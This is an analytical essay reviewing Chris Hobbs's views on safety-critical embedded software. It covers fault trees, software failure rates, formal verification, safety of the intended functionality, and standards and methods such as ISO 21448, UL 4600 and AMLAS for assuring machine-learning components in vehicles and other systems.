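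Hobbs told Embedded that he had used Markov models here and there to detect anomalies, but that modern processors behave too unpredictably for the method to be particularly useful. White objected that if the standards reject machine learning because nobody can audit it, they could hardly accept Markov models, since "the difference is minor". Hobbs blamed the standards' age, and committee members who had learned to program when a processor had one core and ran one task at a time to completion.

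White's comparison goes too far for a model as small as the one above, because an assessor can check three states and a few rates by hand. Hobbs's doubt is more serious, because the result is only as accurate as the rates, and a constant rate is hard to justify for complex software. The publisher's contents list is not enough to establish whether the third edition keeps the chapter.

### Fault trees

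A fault tree starts with a dangerous event and works down through its possible causes. In a Boolean tree, each cause either happens or does not, and gates combine them. An AND gate requires all the causes below it, and an OR gate requires only one. Suppose a smoke alarm stays silent if its sensor fails (a 1% chance) or its battery is flat (2%). An OR gate combines these causes, so the chance of silence is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.

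A Bayesian fault tree replaces the strict gates with probabilities. A flat battery might silence the alarm only 90% of the time, because the alarm also has a mains supply, and the chance of silence falls to 2.8%. The team can also work backwards from a silent alarm to find a 65% chance that the battery was flat. Hobbs values being able to reason both from a fault to its effects and from a failure to its likely causes. *Fault Tree Analysis with Bayesian Belief Networks for Safety-Critical Software* (Hobbs, 2010) applied the method to the core of the QNX operating system. Hobbs considers it suitable for combining "hard and soft evidence", which could mean failure counts and expert opinion.

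Hobbs told Embedded that an operating system can fail in only three ways, so its tree doesn't need thousands of branches. It can miss an event, such as a signal from a sensor, because it is overloaded. It can detect the event but handle it wrongly. Or it can handle the event correctly but corrupt its own internal state, so that it fails on the next one. His team then searched the failure logs to find how often each kind of failure occurred and whether the numbers rose or fell with each release.

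### Whether software can have a failure rate

The first edition's chapter on software failure rates opens with a section called "The underlying heresy". The heresy is presumably that software fails randomly. Hobbs told Embedded that many standards assume it does not, "which of course it does". A logical argument for this view, made in *Formalising a software safety case via belief networks*, is that if the safety target for a whole system is a probability, every critical part needs one too, including the software.

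The simplest evidence for a low rate is a long run without failures. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10^-7 per hour, a team needs a run so long that software failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

t = ln 20 / 10^-7 ≈ 3 × 10^7 hours

That is about 3,400 devices running for a year. The table in IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reprint, requires ten times as many hours for SIL 3, because it uses the strict end of the SIL 3 range, 10^-8 per hour.

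For a function that acts only on demand, the team counts tests instead of hours. Hobbs calculates that the team needs about 53,000 random tests without a failure to be 99.5% confident that the function fails on no more than one in 10,000 demands. If any test fails, the team has to fix the fault and run another 53,000. He thinks the main difficulty is making the tests representative of real use.

Daniels and Tudor reject such calculations for most software, because the chance of failure is not the same on every run. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail the next time, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles leap days could have started on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble, then failed on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each also doesn't show that one copy will run for two hours. Daniels and Tudor accept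 that the calculation may suit a simple interlock that keeps no record of earlier events.

Both sides agree that a program given the same inputs in the same internal state will do the same thing. They disagree about whether it helps to treat the occurrence of a failure-causing combination of inputs and state as random. It helps with the timing bugs that worry Hobbs, because nobody can predict the combination and different devices will hit it at different times. The leap-day bug stops every copy on the same morning, so treating it as random does not help. A failure rate is therefore reasonable as one piece of evidence about timing bugs, but risky as the main claim in a safety case.

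The records used to calculate a failure rate can also be poor. QNX had kept careful records, but Hobbs told Embedded that nobody knew what share of failures customers reported, since a driver whose car radio freezes just turns it off and on again. He was also unsure whether the same failure in every car would count as one failure or a million. *Using Bayesian Modelling to Predict Software Incidents* (Hobbs and Ahmed, 2021) reports only early results from using a Bayesian network to predict defects in embedded software. Even a good prediction of the number of defects would not show how often people run into them.

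Aviation does not use these rates, and its software standard, DO-178C, does not allow them in a safety assessment in the way it allows hardware failure rates. Daniels and Tudor say that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the previous version, DO-178B, failed to meet its requirements. That record is impressive, but citing it is also an argument from service history, applied to a development process instead of a program.

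### Formal verification and testing

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a given property. The first edition teaches two tools, Spin and Rodin. Spin searches the states that a model of the design can reach, looking for one that breaks a rule, and Rodin helps a developer build a model in steps and prove each step consistent with the last. Hobbs's lift example, in *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part I*, has three floors and a controller simple enough to draw on one page. A team could prove that no door ever opens onto an empty shaft but still miss a fault that traps passengers inside, if nobody thought to check that every ride ends.

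Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, backed by testing, to failure rates. They cite a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick on car software with 48 planted errors. A human reviewer, a commercial checking tool and a formal tool called Modelworks each found all 48. Modelworks took 60–80% less time and found an additional, unplanted error. Tudor's company makes Modelworks, so the speed needs independent confirmation, but the trial suggests that formal checking can be practical on industrial code.

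Testing remains necessary, though Hobbs calls it "digital homeopathy" because it exercises so little of a modern program's behaviour. Code coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run, and it can mislead. If a line divides by a number the user enters, one test with the number 2 covers the line completely, but the program still fails when the user enters 0. Static analysis can find this kind of fault. One form of it, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown and works out which values lead the program down each path. Hobbs recommends KLEE, a tool that uses this method to generate test cases automatically.

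He also recommends planting faults. This exercises the recovery code, which ordinary tests rarely reach, and gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. If a team plants 50 faults and its tests find 40 of them along with 20 real ones, the tests are catching about 80%, so there were probably 25 real faults and five are left. The estimate depends on the planted faults resembling the unknown ones, which is difficult to arrange.

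### Languages and compilers

Hobbs told Embedded that IEC 61508 advises against C unless developers keep to a restricted subset, such as MISRA C, and use static analysis to check that they have. QNX's operating system is written in C, but he had grown tired of products for making the language safer and wanted the industry to stop "putting lipstick on the C pig". He wrote a lot of Ada, particularly SPARK, a version of Ada that supports formal proof.

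He thought Rust might be the future once it became stable. For a course he teaches, he had rewritten a bad C program in Rust. The program contained a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two tasks acts first, and the Rust compiler rightly rejected it. A couple of months later, a new version of the compiler accepted the same program, and about six months after that, the compiler gave only a warning. Rust's position has improved since 2022. In 2023 the assessor TÜV SÜD qualified Ferrocene, a Rust compiler from the German company Ferrous Systems, for projects under ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. A team can now avoid the changes in behaviour that Hobbs saw by staying on one qualified version, but Rust still has a much shorter record in safety-critical products than C or Ada.

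Hobbs points out that good code in any language is useless if the compiler translates it wrongly, so the book has a chapter on collecting evidence that development tools work. The amount of evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. A compiler needs more than a test tool because it can put a fault into the product, whereas a test tool can only miss one. A text editor needs little because later checks will examine what the programmer typed. For a compiler, a team might compile and run a large set of programs with known results, compare the output with another compiler's, and keep to the same version and settings throughout the project.

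The same reasoning applies to tools that a team writes for itself. Assessors expect to be able to trace each safety requirement through the design and code to its tests. Hobbs's team wrote its documents in LaTeX, a plain-text typesetting system, with structured comments that a Python script turned into the tracing table. This saved much tedious work, but such a script needs checking too, because a mistake in it could hide an untested requirement.

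## Harm without failure, and machine learning

Fault trees, Markov models and failure rates deal only with harm caused by something breaking. Hobbs told Embedded that most of the danger comes from systems that cause harm while every part does what its designers intended. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that is working as designed.

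### A child on a skateboard

Hobbs explains the idea with an invented example. An autonomous car is travelling along a road with a manually driven car close behind it, and a child on a skateboard is rolling down a hill towards the road. The camera system correctly identifies the child with a probability of more than 80%, with a dog and a blowing paper bag as less likely possibilities. The car also correctly measures the child's speed as 15 km/h. The decision system has a rule that children only travel that fast on bicycles. There is no bicycle, so it rejects "child" and classifies the object as a paper bag. Braking hard for a bag might injure the people in the car behind, so the autonomous car does not brake.

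White objected that a system should not simply ignore an identification. A little arithmetic supports her, using figures that are not Hobbs's. Suppose the camera gives an 87% chance of a child and a 13% chance of a bag, and a bag is 100 times as likely as a child to be moving at 15 km/h. The chance of a child is then

0.87 × 0.01 / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13) ≈ 6%

The bag is now a much more likely explanation than a child, but treating the 6% chance of a child as zero would be dangerous. The car should still brake if hitting a child is more than about 16 times as bad as braking hard for nothing, which it surely is.

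The rule about bicycles is a mistake in the specification, so an engineer could fairly call this a failure. Either way, tests against that specification would all pass, and a calculation based on component failure rates would not account for a wrong assumption about children.

White also suggested braking for anything the car is unsure about. Hobbs answered with the example of the Uber test car that hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. By his account, the developers first programmed the car to stop for anything it did not recognise, and it stopped every ten minutes. They then gave it a list of things to stop for, which included a person riding a bicycle but not a person pushing one.

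Hobbs gave two more examples. In one, which he credits to Nancy Leveson, a US military aircraft was carrying a real missile to another base, along with a dummy to fire at a second aircraft for practice. The pilot correctly gave the command to fire the dummy, but the control software was designed to choose whichever missile was better placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired the real missile and destroyed the second aircraft, whose pilot got out. The other example is hospital devices, some of which have keypads laid out like a telephone and others like a calculator. A nurse who uses 20 of them in a day will eventually type a wrong dose on a device that is working perfectly.

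### The 93% figure

Hobbs told Embedded that a study, "particularly in the medical world", had found that nothing failed in 93% of dangerous situations. He did not name the study or its authors, and the figure remains untraced. In the abstract of his keynote at a 2025 industry event, published by ETAPS (2025), he wrote instead that nothing failed in "almost all dangerous situations", again without a source.

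If failures caused only 7% of dangerous situations, making every failure ten times rarer would prevent only about 6% of those situations. But the figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted. If they counted a nurse's typing error as a case where nothing failed, a high share of such cases in hospitals would be unsurprising and would be little evidence about railway signals or braking systems. Hobbs's examples show that dangerous situations can arise without a failure, but a developer should not quote the 93% figure in a safety case.

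### The ship's radar

Hobbs calls some products "accidental systems", meaning that their parts depend on each other in ways nobody designed or knew about. He describes a study from 2010 in which a ship sailed into an area off the east coast of Britain where GPS was being jammed. The ship's reported position jumped about wildly, as expected, but the radar also unexpectedly failed. The radar's manufacturer insisted that the radar did not use GPS, but the maker of one of its components said that the component used GPS for timing.

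The records of the trials only partly support this story. The lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland jammed GPS around the *Pole Star* off Flamborough Head in 2008 and around the *Galatea* off Newcastle in 2009. In an article written in about 2010 and hosted by Port Technology International (2019), they list radar among the affected systems but also say that jamming does not affect radar directly. The confusion they describe was on the display, which overlaid the positions that ships report by radio and so showed one vessel in two places. Grant, Williams and colleagues report that the *Pole Star*'s crew used radar to hold their course during the jamming in the 2008 trial.

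The version with the lost radar came from Jim Norton, who co-wrote the Royal Academy of Engineering (2011) report on satellite navigation. In iTnews' *Q&A*, he said the ship lost its radar "because that depends on GPS timing". He may have meant the 2009 trial, but he did not mention the conversations with the manufacturers.

A radar can depend on GPS in this way, even if Hobbs's version is wrong in its details. Nautilus Federation's *cause for alarm with onboard technology* quotes the master of the car carrier *Alliance Fairfax*, whose ship encountered jamming near Port Said. The radar presentation failed because the display took its speed input from GPS.

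In *Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, the computer scientist Martyn Thomas had applied the phrase "accidental system" on a larger scale, to all the services, such as ambulance dispatch, ships' navigation and the time-stamping of financial trades, that seem independent but rely on the same faint satellite signals. In the abstract of his 2012 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium talk, *Accidental Systems, Hidden Assumptions and Safety Assurance*, Thomas adds that a primary system and its backup may both be affected. For example, a team would gain little safety from installing two different radars if both needed GPS.

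Hobbs discusses accidental systems together with SOTIF, but the two call for different work, because the skateboard's designers failed to foresee a situation, whereas the radar example involved a connection that its designers had missed. A team can search for hidden connections by removing shared services one at a time, even if it doesn't know beforehand what depends on them.

It should also try degrading those services. In the 2008 trial, strong jamming left receivers with no position, which a crew can at least notice. When the jamming was about as strong as the satellite signals, the receivers gave wrong positions. One position was on land, 22 km west of the ship, but others were only slightly wrong and came with believable speeds.

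### What the three editions cover

White said in 2022 that she knew of SOTIF "only from your book", so the second edition must discuss it, although the publisher's description of that edition does not mention SOTIF. When the second edition appeared, ISO had published only a provisional document on the subject. The first edition predates even that document.

The retailer's description of Hobbs's third edition names the newer standards, but no chapter title on the publisher's page for the book mentions SOTIF or machine learning. The publisher's chapter list is unreliable, and Hobbs could have added the material to existing chapters. A developer who wants the book mainly for machine learning should look through it before buying.

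### ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the SOTIF standard for road vehicles. The developer first describes what a function should do and under what conditions, and identifies the harm it could cause without malfunctioning. The developer then looks for "triggering conditions", circumstances that expose a weakness in the specification, sensors or algorithms. A child on a skateboard is a triggering condition for the rule about bicycles.

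Once the team knows about a hazardous scenario, it can change the design and test the result. The team also has to search for scenarios it doesn't know about, for example through long road trials and varied simulations, until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The search continues after the vehicle is on sale. Hobbs called this approach "semi-structured", which is fair, since no procedure can guarantee that somebody will think of a scenario like the one with the skateboard.

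UL 4600 applies to products that operate without human supervision. It contains long lists of situations and pitfalls, and the developer has to address the relevant ones in the safety case, but it sets no level of performance for the safety case to demonstrate. In one example that Hobbs likes, somebody outside a burning building has called their autonomous car, which has to drive on the wrong side of the road among fire engines, hoses and people. The developer also has to choose measurements that will show, once the product is in service, whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. Hobbs has an interest in the standard as a stakeholder in its technical committee.

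He also pointed out that no list can solve the problem of rare events. Any particular car is unlikely ever to meet an aircraft landing on the road, but over ten years some car somewhere will. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 kinds of surprise and that a car meets each kind once in a billion kilometres. The car will meet a surprise about every 10,000 km, and teaching it to handle any one kind will barely change that rate.

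ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. The developer translates the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable requirements for the learned component, and sets requirements for the training and test data. The developer then analyses how the component's errors could cause harm, argues that the risk is acceptable, and keeps checking that argument while the vehicle is in use. The specification supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a carmaker may need all three.

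### Hobbs's argument about machine learning

An audience member asked Hobbs how to achieve an acceptable probability of safe operation in a system that nobody can fully audit, such as one driven by machine learning. His answer, spread over several minutes, was roughly this:

1. A learned system can perform well for the wrong reason.
2. Even when it works, we do not know how.
3. We therefore cannot predict how it will interact with another learned system.
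4. Testing covers too little of a system's behaviour to make up for this.

Hobbs told a story about autonomous vehicles that performed well for the wrong reasons. A car company in southern Germany trained them until they drove perfectly around a test track, then built an identical track elsewhere, which the cars could not get around. They had learned to turn at particular advertisements, which were different at the new site. Hobbs said he knows the people involved but did not name the company, so this is an anecdote. It illustrates the danger, though it also shows the value of testing, because a single trial at a second site exposed the problem.

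Jonathan Zittrain calls relying on something without knowing how it works "intellectual debt". Hobbs compared it to taking aspirin, which people did for the better part of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. He asked how anyone could have predicted aspirin's interactions with another drug during that time. The comparison is good, but it only partly supports him. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin before they could explain it, because they could observe its effects in patients. However, observing one drug does not show how it will interact with a drug that nobody has yet tried.

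This makes the claim about interactions the most important part of the argument. If two learned components each behave differently in 1,000 kinds of situation, there are a million combinations, and a team that has tested each component thoroughly may have seen very few of them. Hobbs had met a version of the problem while in intensive care with a broken wrist. He was horrified by the number of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections between the devices around him, and wondered whether anyone had designed them to work together.

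His doubts about testing are older and apply to all complex software. In *When Are Software Systems Safe Enough?*, a lecture at Carleton University in Ottawa, Hobbs (2015) cited an international testing standard that treats testing as sampling because nobody can test a complex system exhaustively. One of his closing messages was that "we can no longer test software to ensure that it is working properly". Machine learning adds a difficulty because a long record without failures applies to one trained model, and retraining produces a different one.

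### What Hobbs meant by "impossible"

Hobbs said the audience member's question was "to some extent, impossible to answer". He was talking about how much confidence a developer can justify, and he did not say that nobody should use such systems. According to his ETAPS biography, he has worked with customers on robot surgeons and autonomous heavy trucks. In the keynote, he also asked how to obtain enough assurance to allow a modern system to be deployed, which suggests that he did not want a ban.

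He had also co-written a paper on the possible benefits of autonomy a few months before the interview. *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* (Twomey, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) examines accident reports from air traffic control, aviation, roads and shipping for cases where an autonomous function could have changed the outcome by replacing or helping the human operator. The benefits depend on the assurance that Hobbs finds so hard to provide. Accident reports can also show only where a machine might have prevented an accident, not how many new accidents it might cause.

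Hobbs's emphasis has changed over the decade. The report of the 2015 lecture describes injury that can occur "if a failure occurs". In the 2025 keynote abstract, he argues that harm without failure undermines traditional safety techniques, which are based on the assumption that a system becomes dangerous only when a component malfunctions. He now treats machine learning as part of a wider problem with complex systems.

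According to his publisher's biography, Hobbs had two papers at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in York in February 2025. *Characteristics of Complex Systems* (Hobbs, 2025) describes how to recognise systems that behave unpredictably and can cause harm "more subtle than immediate injury". The Safety-Critical Systems Club's citation index lists no second symposium paper under his name for that month. The second may be the working-group guidance that he edits, which the group presented at the same event.

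That guidance, SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* (2025), starts from the position that traditional techniques cannot adequately analyse complex systems, because nobody can explain emergent behaviour by examining the components separately. It offers other techniques to replace or supplement the traditional ones. The group then tried the guidance on possible projects, and Hobbs and Parsons (2025) report in *Complex Systems Guidance* that surprises during these trials led to changes. Version 2.0 followed in February 2026. The trials are a sensible start, but they cannot show whether a team that follows the guidance will build a safer product.

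### How far the replies go

The most detailed reply to Hobbs's pessimism is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Colin Paterson and colleagues set it out in a 2025 paper. The developer works through six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of a safety argument.

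AMLAS deals well with systems that learn the wrong thing. Developers must justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for the intended use, and verify the model on data not used to train it. A team that recorded every lap on one track, past the same advertisements, would struggle to justify calling its data complete. AMLAS also makes testing more useful by tying each test to a stated safety requirement. But testing still only samples the model's behaviour, and the evidence shows what the model does without explaining how, so AMLAS is meant to limit the consequences of the intellectual debt but does not remove it.

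AMLAS is less useful for interactions. It takes the safety requirements for the learned component from an analysis of the whole system, and that analysis must already be right. In the skateboard example, the component that recognised the child worked correctly, and an assessor using AMLAS could properly have approved it. The mistake was in the rule that used its output. York has a companion method for whole autonomous systems, but the team still has to think of situations like this one or find them by testing.

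In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) take a view close to Hobbs's. They say that growing automation and the use of artificial intelligence lead to emergent complexity, which makes the assurance process uncertain, particularly for SOTIF risks in automated driving. The US National Academies' 2025 report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, also implies that developers do not yet have a complete method, since it sets out a research agenda and calls for machine-learning research to pay more attention to the safety of whole systems.

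The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use artificial intelligence, and lets manufacturers get certain future changes to a model approved in advance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that finish learning before approval, but not those that keep learning in service. Keeping the model fixed, or setting limits on how it may change, means that the evidence for approval still applies to the product people are using. It does not explain how the model works, so although these approvals show that such products can be certified, which Hobbs did not deny, they do less to address his worry about interactions.

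Designers can also add a simpler, conventionally developed monitor that overrides the learned component when it is about to do something dangerous. An assessor can then examine the monitor closely without having to understand everything the component has learned. This works best where the monitor has a clear limit to enforce and a safe state available, as with a robot arm that must stop when somebody enters its work area. On a public road, a monitor that braked for every unexplained object would recreate the problem of the car that stopped every ten minutes.
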